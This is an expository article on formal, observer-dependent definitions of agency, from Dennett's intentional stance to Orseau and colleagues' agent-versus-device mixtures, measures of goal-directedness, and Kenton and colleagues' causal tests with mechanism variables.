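# Formal definitions of agency that depend on an observer or a description

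## Why agency might depend on who is describing the system

In philosophy, biology and artificial intelligence, an agent is something that acts in pursuit of goals. A person buying bread is an agent, and most people would agree that a dog digging for a bone is one too, but a stone rolling downhill is not. Researchers in several fields have tried to define agency precisely enough to determine whether any given physical object or computer program is an agent. Many have found that the answer depends partly on the object and partly on choices made by whoever is asking, including which explanations to consider, which variables to measure, and where the object ends and its surroundings begin. A *relative definition* of agency is one whose result depends on some choice that the system itself does not fix. A *frame* is the whole set of such choices.

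A stone, a thermostat and a chess program all obey the laws of physics, and someone with enough data and computing power could in principle predict each of them from those laws alone. Yet hardly anyone explains a falling stone by what it wants, while almost everyone who plays against a chess program thinks about its moves that way. The thermostat falls somewhere between the two. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2024) describes a long-running disagreement in which some authors count thermostats and guided torpedoes as agents, and others hold that they only behave, in some ways, as if they were.

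### Dennett's stances

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed that the difference lies in how we explain these things. In *Intentional Systems* (1971), he asked how an opponent might predict a chess computer's moves. From the *physical stance*, the opponent would find out the machine's physical state and use the laws of nature to work out which move it will print. That would work in principle, but Dennett thought it a "pointless and herculean labor". From the *design stance*, the opponent skips the physics and assumes that each part of the machine and its program does the job its designer gave it. From the *intentional stance*, the opponent ignores the program as well. He assumes that the machine wants to win and has information about the rules and the position, then works out the most rational move and predicts that the machine will make it. Dennett thought the best chess programs were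 already too complex in 1971 for even their own designers to predict from the design stance.

The intentional stance requires very little knowledge of a system's internal workings. If a mouse can see a cat waiting at one hole and cheese at another, we can predict which way it will go without knowing any neurology. We only need to attribute to it beliefs about where the cat and the cheese are, and desires to eat and to avoid danger.

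One can explain any object's behaviour by treating it as an agent with beliefs and desires. Dennett (1981) raised this problem in *True Believers*, using the lectern in his lecture room as an example. If the lectern is a perfectly rational agent that believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to remain there, it should stay put, and it does. Dennett answered that this description gains us nothing, because we already knew the lectern would stay still and chose its beliefs and desires to fit.

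A description in terms of goals must therefore do better than the alternatives. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) makes this comparison for Dennett's examples. Newtonian physics directly explains why a falling stone follows a parabola, while saying that the stone wants to reach the ground leaves the parabola unexplained. For the thermostat, the two descriptions are about equally simple ("if the temperature is below the setting, heat" against "keep the temperature near the setting"), which is why it is such a hard case. The goal description is much simpler for the network inside AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. That network can play well even without searching ahead, and its mechanical description is mostly an enormous list of apparently arbitrary numbers, whereas "it wants to win at Go" takes one line.

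In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett gives a reason why explaining behaviour by goals is sometimes better than explaining it mechanically. He argues that an animal looks for food in many ways and in response to many sensations, and that it is not credible that physiology would reveal anything common to all those episodes but absent from the animal's other behaviour. The description "it is looking for food" does capture what they have in common. A simple thermostat has one sensor and one switch, so the mechanical explanation already covers everything it does.

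### From a useful description to a relative one

If we attribute goals to a system because doing so is useful, whether it has goals may depend on who finds the attribution useful. Dennett accepted this from the start, writing that a thing is an intentional system "only in relation to the strategies of someone" trying to explain and predict it. The same person can take the intentional stance when playing against a computer, the design stance when redesigning it and the physical stance when repairing it.

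Observers also differ in what they know and what they can calculate. Someone with no mechanical aptitude may find it useful to think of a thermostat as wanting the room warm, while an engineer who understands the mechanism has no need to. Dennett discusses an objection from Robert Nozick that extends this to Martians who find humans as simple as engineers find thermostats, and who can predict Wall Street particle by particle. If being an agent only means that talk of goals improves an observer's predictions, then no human is an agent relative to the Martians. Dennett rejected that conclusion because he thought the Martians would be missing real patterns in human behaviour.

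The step from "usefully described as an agent" to "an agent relative to a describer" requires two premises. The first, that usefulness varies between describers, is hard to deny. Many people reject the second, that being an agent is nothing more than being usefully describable as one. McGregor and colleagues avoid having to settle the second premise by studying "as-if" agency. They try to define exactly what it means to treat a system as if it were an agent, and leave open whether a "true" agent would need something further. Their theory can therefore be useful even to a reader who is certain that thermostats have no desires.

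### The tools that the definitions share

Most of the formal work starts from a *system*, the thing being judged, which usually receives an input and returns an output at each of a series of time steps. For a thermostat, the input is a temperature reading and the output is "heat" or "don't heat". A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each output after each possible history of inputs and outputs. A simple thermostat's policy might be to heat with probability 1 if the latest reading is below 20 °C, and with probability 0 otherwise. A policy covers every possible history, including those that never happen. Someone who has watched a thermostat only in July has seen very little of its policy, which limits what they can infer from its behaviour.

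**Utility.** A *utility function*, or *reward function*, gives a number to what happens at each step. One that suits the thermostat gives 1 whenever the room is within a degree of 20 °C and 0 otherwise. A policy is *optimal* for a utility function if no other policy has a higher expected total, where the total usually gives later steps less weight:

$$V = \mathbb{E}\left[u_0 + \gamma u_1 + \gamma^2 u_2 + \dots\right], \qquad 0 \le \gamma < 1.$$

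Here $u_k$ is the utility at step $k$ and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The expectation depends on how the surroundings respond to the system's outputs, so nobody can tell from a policy alone what it is good for. If the same thermostat controls a cooler instead of a heater, the policy that used to keep the room near 20 °C makes a cold room colder.

**Bayes' rule.** To compare two explanations of the same behaviour, one asks how probable each of them made it:

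$$\frac{P(A \mid \text{data})}{P(B \mid \text{data})} = \frac{P(\text{data} \mid A)}{P(\text{data} \mid B)} \times \frac{P(A)}{P(B)}.$$

The last fraction is the ratio of the *priors*, the probabilities the observer gave the two hypotheses before seeing any data. Suppose a small wheeled robot reaches a fork five times, with a lamp sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right, and turns towards the lamp every time. Hypothesis A is that the robot is trying to reach the lamp but turns the wrong way one time in ten, which gives the data a probability of 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. Hypothesis B is that it turns at random, which gives 0.5⁵, or about 0.03. The data favour A by roughly 19 to 1. An observer who began with even odds is now 95 per cent sure of A, while one who began by giving A a 1 in 100 chance is only 16 per cent sure. After ten more turns towards the lamp, the second observer would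 be more than 98 per cent sure.

Hypothesis C is that a wire runs from each light sensor to the motor on the opposite side, so that the robot turns towards whichever side is brighter, again with one error in ten. C raises the same problem as the thermostat, because it gives every turn at the fork exactly the same probability as A. No number of further trials there can separate the two, so the observer's choice between them depends on their prior.

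In reinforcement learning, a program learns a policy that earns a high reward. *Inverse reinforcement learning* starts from behaviour and looks for a reward function that the behaviour would score highly on. Someone watching a thermostat might consider three possible goals: keeping the room near 20 °C, keeping it near 25 °C, and burning as much gas as possible. When the heater goes off at 20 °C, the last two become less plausible.

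Inferring a system's goal from its behaviour has a well-known flaw. A reward function that gives zero to everything makes all actions equally good, so any behaviour is optimal for it. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) takes this as evidence that behaviour alone never settles whether a system has a meaningful goal, and that the observer has to add a further principle, such as a preference for simple explanations. Bayes' rule partly fixes the flaw. If an agent with nothing to gain picks evenly among its options, the zero reward predicts uniformly random choices, and it quickly becomes less probable than any goal that predicts the observed behaviour well. But the observer still has to supply the assumption about how agents choose and a prior over goals.

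**Seeing and intervening.** A causal model lists variables and gives an equation for how each one depends on its causes. An *intervention* replaces one of those equations, for instance with a fixed value, and leaves the others unchanged. Suppose three in ten evenings are cold, and the thermostat turns the heater on on those evenings and no others. Someone who sees the heater running can be certain that the evening is cold, but someone who switches it on by hand learns nothing about the weather. In symbols, $P(\text{cold} \mid \text{on}) = 1$ but $P(\text{cold} \mid do(\text{on})) = 0.3$, where *do* marks the intervention.

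The distinction matters for agency because watching alone can mislead. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) point out in *Discovering Agents* that a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is perfectly suited to stopping the water. An observer could watch the rock for years without seeing any evidence against the theory that stopping the water is its goal. But if someone widened the pipe, the rock would not respond. People already use this kind of test informally. Zarncke (2025) remarks in *Unsupervised Agent Discovery* that to find out whether something is an agent, we prod it and see whether it evades.

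### Three things a definition can be relative to

Authors who call agency relative do not all think it is relative to the same thing, so they agree much less than they appear to.

Sometimes agency depends on **the observer's hypotheses and prior**. Two people who watch the same robot at the same fork can assign different probabilities to its having a goal, because they started with different priors or because one of them never thought of the wire. This kind of relativity is the closest to Dennett's and in some ways the mildest. More data can bring observers together, as the sceptic's move from 16 to 98 per cent suggests, provided that their hypotheses make different predictions about something they observe.

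Before anyone can assess a system for agency, somebody has to choose **the variables and the boundary**. Orseau and colleagues assume a clearly identified system with known inputs and outputs. But the boundary can shift. Abel and colleagues borrow an example from the physicist Niels Bohr, in which a stick may count as part of the person holding it or as part of the surroundings, depending on what the person is doing with it. The choice of variables can also change the result. Kenton and colleagues describe a mouse that chooses a direction, ends up on a square and may find cheese there. If the cheese is left out of the model, their method will label the mouse's position as the goal. Even the names in a dataset can settle in advance what counts as an agent. Zarncke gives the example of a column headed "player1_position", which presupposes a player.

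An observer who has settled all this and knows exactly how the system works inside still has to choose **the interpretation of its internal states**. Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021), in *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*, describe a machine that receives a series of two possible observations, say heads and tails, and stores only the number of heads minus the number of tails. Its state can be read as a belief about which of two biased coins is producing the tosses. If the coins land heads 60 and 40 per cent of the time, and the machine starts with even odds, a stored value of 2 represents a 69 per cent belief in the first coin. If they land heads 75 and 25 per cent of the time, the same value represents a 90 per cent belief. Under either reading, the belief changes with every toss exactly as Bayes' rule requires. Further study of the machine's workings cannot show which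 reading is correct, so more data doesn't reduce this dependence on the observer, as it does the influence of the sceptic's prior.

### Five positions

Orseau and colleagues treat a system as an agent, with some probability and from some observer's point of view, to the extent that assuming it pursues a goal predicts its outputs better than a direct rule from inputs to outputs does. Kenton and colleagues define agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions affected the world differently, and they grant that their results depend on the variables in the model. Zarncke looks for agents in raw, unlabelled data, as clusters of variables that a boundary separates statistically from everything else, within a chosen tolerance. In *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, Biehl and Virgo (2022) define an agent as a system together with a consistent interpretation of it as holding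 beliefs and acting optimally on them towards a goal. Abel and colleagues make the broadest claim, that every measurement of a system's agency needs a reference frame because each condition for agency needs one.

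## Orseau and colleagues: an agent is a system better predicted by a goal than by a rule

Orseau and colleagues turned Dennett's comparison of stances into a calculation. Their observer records a system's inputs and outputs and considers two families of explanation. A *device* explanation is a rule that leads directly from inputs to outputs, such as "if there is a wall ahead, turn right". In an *agent* explanation, the outputs are those that would best serve a goal. The observer calculates how probable the observed outputs are under each family, then uses Bayes' rule to find the probability that the system is an agent.

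### The two mixtures

Suppose the observer has recorded $T$ steps, with inputs $x_1,\dots,x_T$ and outputs $y_1,\dots,y_T$. A device $d$ gives a probability to every output after every history, so it is simply a policy that someone has written down without mentioning a goal. Multiplying together the probabilities it gave to $y_1$, $y_2$ and so on produces $d(y_{1:T}\mid x_{1:T})$, the probability of the whole record if $d$ is the right rule. The observer doesn't know which rule is right, so they give each one a prior weight $w_d$, with the weights summing to 1, and take the average:

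$$M_d(y_{1:T}\mid x_{1:T}) = \sum_d w_d\, d(y_{1:T}\mid x_{1:T}).$$

A *mixture* is a weighted average of many hypotheses' predictions. As the record grows, the rules that predicted it badly contribute almost nothing to the average, so an observer using the mixture gradually learns which rule fits.

The agent mixture takes more work, because a goal alone doesn't predict any behaviour. The observer also needs a model of the surroundings, which gives the probability of each input after each history. With that in hand, they take each candidate utility function $u$ and find the set $\mathcal{Y}^*_k$ of outputs at step $k$ that have the highest expected discounted total. A perfectly rational agent would always choose from this set. Orseau and colleagues allow for mistakes by assuming an *epsilon-greedy* policy, a standard choice in reinforcement learning. With probability $1-\epsilon$ the agent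 takes one of the best outputs, with probability $\epsilon$ it takes one of the others, and in either case it picks evenly among them:

$$\pi_{u,\epsilon}(y_k) = \begin{cases}\dfrac{1-\epsilon}{|\mathcal{Y}^*_k|} & \text{if } y_k \text{ is one of the best outputs,}\\[2ex] \dfrac{\epsilon}{|\mathcal{Y}|-|\mathcal{Y}^*_k|} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Here $|\mathcal{Y}|$ is the number of possible outputs and $|\mathcal{Y}^*_k|$ the number of best ones.

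Nobody tells the observer the error rate $\epsilon$, so they average over every value from 0 to 1, with equal weight on each. If $T_u^+$ of the $T$ outputs were among the best for $u$, the part of the probability that depends on $\epsilon$ is $(1-\epsilon)^{T_u^+}\epsilon^{\,T-T_u^+}$. Its integral is a standard one, the Beta function, and the result has a closed form:

$$\pi_u(y_{1:T}\mid x_{1:T}) = \prod_{k\text{ best}}\frac{1}{|\mathcal{Y}^*_k|}\;\prod_{k\text{ not best}}\frac{1}{|\mathcal{Y}|-|\mathcal{Y}^*_k|}\;\times\;\frac{1}{(T+1)\binom{T}{T_u^+}}.$$

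The agent mixture is then $M_g = \sum_u w_u \pi_u$, with a prior weight $w_u$ for each goal. Orseau and colleagues give the two families equal prior probability, one half each. The halves cancel in Bayes' rule, which leaves

$$P(\text{agent}\mid\text{history}) = \frac{M_g}{M_d+M_g}.$$

The wheeled robot described earlier came to a fork five times and turned towards the lamp every time. At each fork, exactly one of its two possible outputs is best for reaching the lamp, so the closed form gives this record a probability of 1/6, or about 0.17. An observer who had assumed an error rate of one in ten gave the same record a probability of 0.59. The closed form gives a lower probability because it does not assume that the error rate is known in advance. If the robot had made one wrong turn in the five, the closed form would give 1/30, barely more than the 1/32 for a robot that turns at random.

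Now suppose the observer's devices are all the rules with one entry for "lamp on the left" and another for "lamp on the right", and the observer averages evenly over the possible values of each entry, as before. If the lamp was on the left three times and on the right twice, the three left turns have a probability of 1/4 and the two right turns 1/3, so the whole record has a probability of 1/12. The probability that the robot is an agent is then two thirds. The goal predicts the record better because it has one unknown, the error rate, for both lamp positions, whereas a rule has a separate entry to learn for each.

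Suppose an observer considers only one device, the crossed wires, again with an unknown error rate. The device hypothesis then also gives the observed behavior a probability of 1/6, so the observer's probability that the system is an agent stays at one half.

### Choosing the weights

The result depends on which rules and goals the observer includes and how they weight them. For the most general version, Orseau and colleagues use Ray Solomonoff's 1964 theory of prediction. The observer considers every rule that a computer program could carry out, and gives a program of $\ell$ bits a weight of $2^{-\ell}$, so that each extra bit halves the weight. If the system follows a rule that takes 200 bits to write down, the mixture's predictions are at most 200 bits worse in total than those of someone who knew the rule from the start, no matter how long the record is. The observer can weight utility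 functions in the same way. They then look for the goals that would have led AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical model of an ideal reinforcement learner, to behave as the system did.

No computer can calculate Solomonoff's mixture exactly. Using it as a prior also nearly erases the distinction between agents and devices, because one of the programs on the list of devices is a general planner, which takes any goal and works out the best action. Describing any agent as a device therefore adds only the fixed length of the planner's program.

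Orseau and colleagues' alternative is the *speed prior*, which also lowers a program's weight according to how long it takes to run. A device that plans internally now gets a lower weight because planning takes time. This creates the reverse problem. In the agent family, the observer does the planning by solving the standard equation for optimal behaviour (the Bellman equation), and the time this takes doesn't lower the goal's weight. Anyone can also rewrite a device as an agent whose goal is to do whatever the device does. Everything may then look like an agent, because planning time is penalized only in devices.

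Their remedy is to give a goal that takes $\ell$ bits to state a weight of $2^{-2\ell}$ instead of $2^{-\ell}$. A 20-bit goal then starts with a weight of about one in a trillion instead of one in a million. This penalizes contrived goals heavily, since a goal that lists the observed actions needs as many bits as the list. But the remedy seems ad hoc. The theory contains no reason for the factor to be 2 rather than 1.5 or 3, and a person with genuinely complicated wishes gets the same penalty as a lectern with invented ones.

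They also mention, but don't develop, a prior that depends on the observer's computing power and background knowledge. This is the closest of the options to what Dennett had in mind, since the engineer and the person with no mechanical aptitude could then reach different conclusions about the same thermostat.

### The gridworld experiment

Orseau and colleagues tried the definition out in a small grid maze with a red, a green, a blue and a magenta balloon at fixed positions. A yellow triangle can move up, down, left or right unless a wall blocks it. The experimenters steered the triangle themselves, choosing paths that look purposeful, mechanical or random. There was therefore no hidden goal for the method to recover, and its output can only be judged by whether it seems reasonable.

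The device hypotheses are tables. A device's next move depends on its last move and on what is in the cell in front of it: a wall, an empty space or one of the four balloons. That makes 24 contexts, and since each could lead to any of four moves, there are 4²⁴, or about 280 trillion, different tables before allowing for errors. The observer doesn't have to go through them one at a time. If $T_c$ is the number of visits to context $c$, and $T_{c,i}$ the number of times that move $i$ followed, averaging over all possible move probabilities gives

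$$M_d = \prod_c \frac{3!\,\prod_{i=1}^{4} T_{c,i}!}{(T_c+3)!}.$$

The observer gives the system's move a probability of 1/4 the first time they see a context. If the system keeps making the same move in that context, the observer gives it a probability of 2/5 the second time, 1/2 the third, and more each time after that.

The agent hypotheses are four goals, one per balloon, with equal weights and a reward of 1 for reaching the balloon. They assume that the agent knows the whole maze and its position in it. The devices have access to only one cell and one move, and this difference affects how to interpret the results.

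In the simplest path, the triangle circles a small loop for 25 steps. It always moves right after moving up, for example, and down after moving right, so there are four contexts, each with a single consistent move. The triangle visits one context seven times and the others six times each. The formula gives a probability of 1/120 for the first context and 1/84 for each of the other three, which multiply to about 1 in 71 million. Such small numbers are easier to handle as *negative log likelihoods*, the natural logarithm of the probability with the sign reversed. The figure here is 18.08, and a lower figure means a better prediction. (Orseau and colleagues print 18.01, but the posterior they print below it agrees with 18.08.) Predicting from the four goals gives a much worse figure, 37.48, because a circling triangle spends much of its time moving away from any given balloon.

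| Path | Devices | Agents | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circling for 25 steps | 18.08 | 37.48 | 270 million to 1 for a device |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | 940 to 1 for an agent |
| Slow route to the blue balloon | 83.53 | 72.04 | 98,000 to 1 for an agent |
| Following the walls | 26.09 | 43.33 | 31 million to 1 for a device |
| 100 random moves | 141.64 | 144.11 | 12 to 1 for a device |

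Raising $e$ to the difference between the two figures in a row gives the factor by which the observer's odds change. For the straight path the difference is 6.85, and $e^{6.85}$ is about 940. Since the observer began with even odds, the odds that the triangle is an agent are now about 940 to 1, a probability of 99.9 per cent.

The odds only compare the two families with each other, so they can be large even when neither family predicts well. On the slow route, the triangle took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon when 36 would have been enough. Someone who guessed "one in four" at every step would score 66 × ln 4, or about 91.5, so the agent mixture's 72.04 is a modest improvement on guessing. The odds are still 98,000 to 1 in its favor because the device mixture scored worse, at 83.53.

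On the random path, both mixtures score worse than guessing, which would score about 138.6. Yet the observer assigns a 92 per cent probability to the triangle being a device. Orseau and colleagues read the two high scores as a sign that neither kind of explanation works. The calculation cannot produce that result, because it assumes that every system is either an agent or a device. If the observer added a third hypothesis, that the triangle moves at random, and gave all three the same prior, the random hypothesis would end up with a probability of roughly 95 per cent and the device hypothesis with about 5 per cent.

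Wall-following is a more interesting case because the triangle seems to want to avoid walls. Orseau and colleagues think this impression goes away once we notice the simple rule, "when there is a wall in front, turn right". Their figures don't quite test this, since the only goals in the agent mixture are the four balloons, and the odds of 31 million to 1 are odds against those. I would still expect the device to predict better if "avoid walls" were added to the goals. In open space nearly every move avoids the walls, so that goal gives the triangle no reason to keep going straight, and an observer who assumed it would lose accuracy at every step. The stone and its parabola raise the same problem.

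### One path, two opposite conclusions

The clearest demonstration that the definition is relative is a path on which the triangle sets off towards one balloon, turns round before getting there, and goes to the green one instead. The device mixture scores 64.49. An agent mixture in which every agent keeps the same goal scores 92.14, so an observer who uses it concludes that the triangle is a device, at odds of about a trillion to 1. If the observer keeps the same devices but allows agents to switch goals, the agent mixture scores 30.30 on the same path, and the odds become 700 trillion to 1 that the triangle is an agent.

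To allow for switching, Orseau and colleagues borrowed a technique from data compression. After each step, the observer updates the weight of every goal by Bayes' rule and then sets aside a small share in case the agent is about to change its goal:

$$w_{t+1}(u) = \frac{t}{t+1}\,w'_t(u) + \frac{1}{t+1}\,w_1(u),$$

where $w'_t$ is the updated weight and $w_1$ the original one. The share set aside shrinks over time. If the agent never switches, the whole precaution costs the observer at most $\ln(t+1)$, which is only 3.7 after 40 steps. Each actual switch costs more, about 4.8 at step 30 with four goals to choose from. One switch is well worth that price on this path, but a system that changed direction every few steps would incur it over and over, and a device would soon become the better explanation. This is why Orseau and colleagues say that agents may switch goals as long as they do so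 rarely. (The technique didn't combine well with the closed form for the error rate, so for this path they used 50 fixed error rates instead.)

The idea that observers should allow for changes of goal came from psychology. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, showed people animations of a small circle moving through a maze and asked which of three marked places it was heading for. They compared the answers with several Bayesian models. In two of their three experiments, the model that best matched the answers was one in which the circle could change its goal along the way. In the third, people watched several complete paths and predicted the next one, and the best model was one in which the circle had a fixed stop on the way to its final goal. Its predictions correlated at 0.96 with people's answers, against 0.54 for the model with changing goals,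 which treated each detour as a new arbitrary change of goal and so predicted more such changes.

People therefore seem to adjust the kind of goal they consider to the behaviour they see. Baker and colleagues checked whether this was reasonable by calculating how well each model explained all the paths in each experiment. In every experiment, the model that best explained the paths also best matched people's judgements. They also sketched a two-level calculation in which an observer first chooses between intentional and inanimate explanations of a movement, then picks a particular explanation of that kind. The agent and device mixtures implement this calculation.

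Observers might be able to settle their differences by pooling their hypotheses. The switching mixture includes every agent that never switches, so an observer who adopts it loses very little on ordinary paths and gains more than 60 points on this one. An observer who reached the opposite conclusion had just left out some of the hypotheses.

But an observer can also enlarge the list of devices. Orseau and colleagues let agents change goals halfway but didn't let devices change tables, and they gave devices a memory of only one move. There is no obvious place to stop adding rules, and an observer who adds every computable rule returns to Solomonoff's prior, where a planner counts as a device. The definition therefore separates agents from devices only if someone chooses a limit for the observer's list of rules.

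### Goals without planning, and mistakes that make sense

Orseau and colleagues did not run the calculation for Dennett's examples. For the thermostat, the probability that it is an agent would start near one half and stay there, because its goal-based and rule-based descriptions are about equally long and predict the same outputs.

The AlphaGo network shows that an agent, in this sense, need not plan. The network turns a board position directly into a move, so mechanically it is as much a device as the wall-follower, but the goal of winning is still by far the shorter description. An observer who classifies a system as an agent by this definition learns how best to predict it, but not whether it contains a goal or looks ahead.

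The example also exposes a weakness in the epsilon-greedy assumption. Nobody can calculate which Go moves are best, and even if somebody could, the network's mistakes would not be random. A mediocre chess player's mistakes aren't random either. The player is clearly trying to win but often misses the best move, usually choosing one that looks sensible instead. An observer who expects the player to throw away a queen as readily as to choose the second-best move will predict badly. The general theory can partly account for this, because it lets an agent be uncertain about its environment and learn as it goes. In the experiments, though, the agents know their environment fully and make mistakes at random.

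MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, describe the work of Orseau and colleagues as the closest to their own, and they replace this part of it. For each level of success that an agent could achieve, they take the most random policy that achieves it, so as to assume as little as possible about how the agent chooses. For a single decision this gives

$$\pi(a\mid s) = \frac{e^{\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U\mid a,s]}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U\mid a',s]}},$$

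where $a$ is the action, $s$ the situation and $\beta$ a measure of competence. Costly mistakes are now rarer than cheap ones. Suppose a chess player has three moves, with winning chances of 50, 45 and 0 per cent. With $\beta = 10$ the policy chooses them 62, 38 and 0.4 per cent of the time. An epsilon-greedy player who finds the best move equally often would choose each of the other two 19 per cent of the time, including the one that loses at once.

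MacDermott and colleagues then measure how much better the best-fitting policy of this kind predicts the system than chance does. In their example, a mouse has cheese on its left or its right. If it goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time, its goal-directedness is 0.19. If it always does so, it scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options. Doubling all the utilities does not change the score, because the best-fitting $\beta$ halves. A system that cannot affect what the utility function depends on always scores zero.

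MacDermott and colleagues' measure accounts better for mistakes, but it tests whether a goal predicts behaviour better than chance, whereas Orseau and colleagues test whether a goal predicts it better than a mechanical rule. A thermostat whose every action is the uniquely best one for keeping the room warm therefore gets the highest possible score on MacDermott and colleagues' measure. Without the comparison to a simple rule, the thermostat is no longer a borderline case, and there is no longer a reason to think that it or a stone might be better described without a goal.

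Both approaches can score a system that always fails at a goal as highly as one that always succeeds. Orseau and colleagues average over error rates up to 1, so a robot that turned away from the lamp five times out of five would also get 1/6 under the goal of reaching it. The effect is much weaker with four possible moves, because the formula splits the error rate among the three wrong ones. MacDermott and colleagues point out that on their measure, too, a system that does as badly as possible is as goal-directed as one that does as well as possible. They argue that neither result is likely to be an accident, and suggest adding a minus sign for anyone who wants to distinguish the two.

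### What the observer has to supply beforehand

Orseau and colleagues take the system and its inputs and outputs as given, for simplicity. In the maze, the experimenters chose to treat the triangle as the system and everything else as its environment. They also decided what a device could sense. The likelihoods cover only what the system actually did, so they cannot be used to settle Kenton and colleagues' case of the rock in the pipe.

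The maze is a toy example, and the experimenters chose its four goals. In a realistic setting, the observer would need to search a huge space of possible goals and work out optimal behaviour for each. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, tried to avoid this search by training a classifier. They generated 10,000 random environments, each with ten states and four actions, and produced optimal policies for half and random policies for the other half. The classifier learned to estimate whether a policy was optimal or random, and its estimate gives a ratio similar to $M_g/M_d$, with random policies in place of devices. The most useful feature was whether a policy stayed in the same state. Policies that pursued a reward did this less often and tended to keep more states within reach.

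Xu and Rivera then trained copies of the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, Meta's language model. They trained some on every token of the answers to mathematics problems and others on a single random token per answer, as stand-ins for frequent and rare rewards. A classifier that saw the models' internal activations could tell the copies apart with an accuracy above 70 per cent, even on a second set of problems. This shows that the two kinds of training leave different traces, but not that the classifier detects a goal. The experiment doesn't test the assumed link from rare rewards to goal-directedness.

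Orseau and colleagues also say that comparing their results with human judgements would be informative, but they did not do so. The experiments by Baker and colleagues cannot provide these judgements, because the researchers told participants that the moving circles were intelligent aliens, so nobody had to decide whether a circle was an agent. *Mental inference* comes a little closer. In that study, people watched short animations of a moving figure and could accurately judge its mental capacities after a few seconds. But they were choosing between kinds of mind, and the options did not include a wall-following triangle, which has no mind on Orseau and colleagues' account.

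## Kenton and colleagues: an agent is a system that would adapt if its actions had different effects

A mouse in the middle of a row of three squares always goes right, and it usually finds cheese there. An observer could not tell from a complete record of its movements whether it goes right in order to get the cheese. As with the thermostat, an observer using Orseau and colleagues' calculation would stay close to even odds. Kenton and colleagues object that this will happen with any system that has only a few possible behaviours.

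They propose moving the cheese instead, and giving the mouse time to learn that the cheese is now usually on the left. If the mouse starts going left, the cheese was its reason for going right before. If it keeps going right, its behavior only happened to suit the result, like that of the rock in the pipe. Kenton and colleagues turn this test into a series of experiments that someone could in principle run on any system whose variables they can measure and change.

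### Causal models with mechanism variables

A *structural causal model* is a causal model whose equations can include random noise. Kenton and colleagues' mouse example has three variables. $D$ is the direction the mouse chooses, 1 for right and 0 for left. $X$ is the square where it ends up. $U$ is 1 if the mouse gets the cheese and 0 if it doesn't. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it meant to go with probability $p = 0.75$ and otherwise slips to the opposite side. The cheese is on the right with probability $q = 0.9$.

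A mouse that chooses right gets the cheese if it keeps its footing and the cheese is on the right, or if it slips and the cheese is on the left:

$$P(U=1 \mid do(D=1)) = pq + (1-p)(1-q) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70.$$

Choosing left works only 30 per cent of the time. The difference between the two chances simplifies to

$$(2p-1)(2q-1),$$

which is 0.4 here. If experimenters change $q$ from 0.9 to 0.1, the difference becomes −0.4. Going left now succeeds 70 per cent of the time, and a mouse that wants cheese will switch.

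An ordinary causal model cannot represent that switch. The experimenters have changed the equation for $U$, and nothing in the model connects it to the equation for $D$. Researchers usually assume that causal mechanisms are independent, so that changing one doesn't change the others. For instance, air temperature depends on altitude in the same way in a flat country as in a mountainous one. The assumption fails wherever there is an agent, because how an agent chooses depends on how other things work.

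Kenton and colleagues therefore pair every variable with a *mechanism variable*, written with a tilde, which sets how the first variable depends on its causes. $\tilde X$ is the slipperiness of the ice, $\tilde U$ is where the cheese tends to be, and $\tilde D$ is the mouse's decision rule. The original three are *object-level* variables. Mechanism variables can influence one another, and an arrow from $\tilde U$ to $\tilde D$ means that the mouse's rule depends on where the cheese tends to be. The construction comes from *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023), by Lewis Hammond and colleagues, who added mechanism variables to models of games in which the players and their goals are already labelled. Kenton and colleagues removed those labels because the experiments are meant to discover which variables they belong to.

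Suppose the mouse plays thousands of rounds and learns only from earlier ones. If experimenters change where the cheese tends to be in every round, they have made a *mechanism intervention*, and the mouse can adjust. If they place the mouse on the left-hand square in a single round, they have intervened on an object-level variable, and the mouse's rule for choosing a square stays the same. To measure that rule, they wait until the mouse has stopped learning and then count how often it goes right, though an exact measurement would take infinitely many rounds.

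Arrows between mechanisms often point backwards in time. The mouse chooses before it reaches the cheese, yet the arrow goes from $\tilde U$ to $\tilde D$. Kenton and colleagues explain where such arrows come from using the example of a program that repeatedly pulls one of several levers and receives a reward. They first model two rounds separately. The reward rule, which determines how the levers give rewards, affects the reward in round 1, and the program uses that reward to choose its policy for round 2. They then leave round 1's lever and reward out of the model, so a direct arrow connects the reward rule in round 1 to the policy in round 2. Finally, they merge the two reward rules into one variable and the two policies into another. Intervening on a merged variable means setting it in both rounds, while measuring it means looking at its value in round 2. The merged model has a single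 arrow from the reward rule to the policy, which represents influence from round 1 on round 2 and not influence backwards in time.

### Two tests for a terminal edge

The mouse responds to the ice as well as to the cheese. If the floor becomes so slippery that the mouse slips more often than not, it has the best chance of reaching the right-hand square by heading left. The sign in the formula flips whenever either $p$ or $q$ crosses one half, so both $\tilde X$ and $\tilde U$ have arrows into $\tilde D$. But the mouse cares about its position only as a means to the cheese. To separate what an agent values for its own sake from what it only uses as a means, Kenton and colleagues cut causal links and check which responses remain.

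To cut a variable $V$ off from its causes, experimenters set its mechanism so that $V$ ignores them:

$$P(V \mid \text{causes of } V,\ do(\tilde V = \tilde v)) = P(V \mid do(\tilde V = \tilde v)).$$

They could place the cheese by tossing a fair coin ($q = 0.5$), so that the mouse's position doesn't affect its chance of success. Or they could make the floor so icy that the mouse is equally likely to end up on either side whichever way it sets off ($p = 0.5$). Both are mechanism interventions, so the mouse can learn about them.

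One way to test whether an agent values a variable for itself or only as a means is to cut the variable's effects and see whether the agent still responds. The mouse's position affects only whether it gets the cheese. If a coin toss decides where the cheese goes, $2q-1$ is zero and neither direction is better, so the mouse stops responding to the ice. This shows that its position was only a means. Getting the cheese has no further effects in this model, so there is nothing to cut and the response to the cheese survives.

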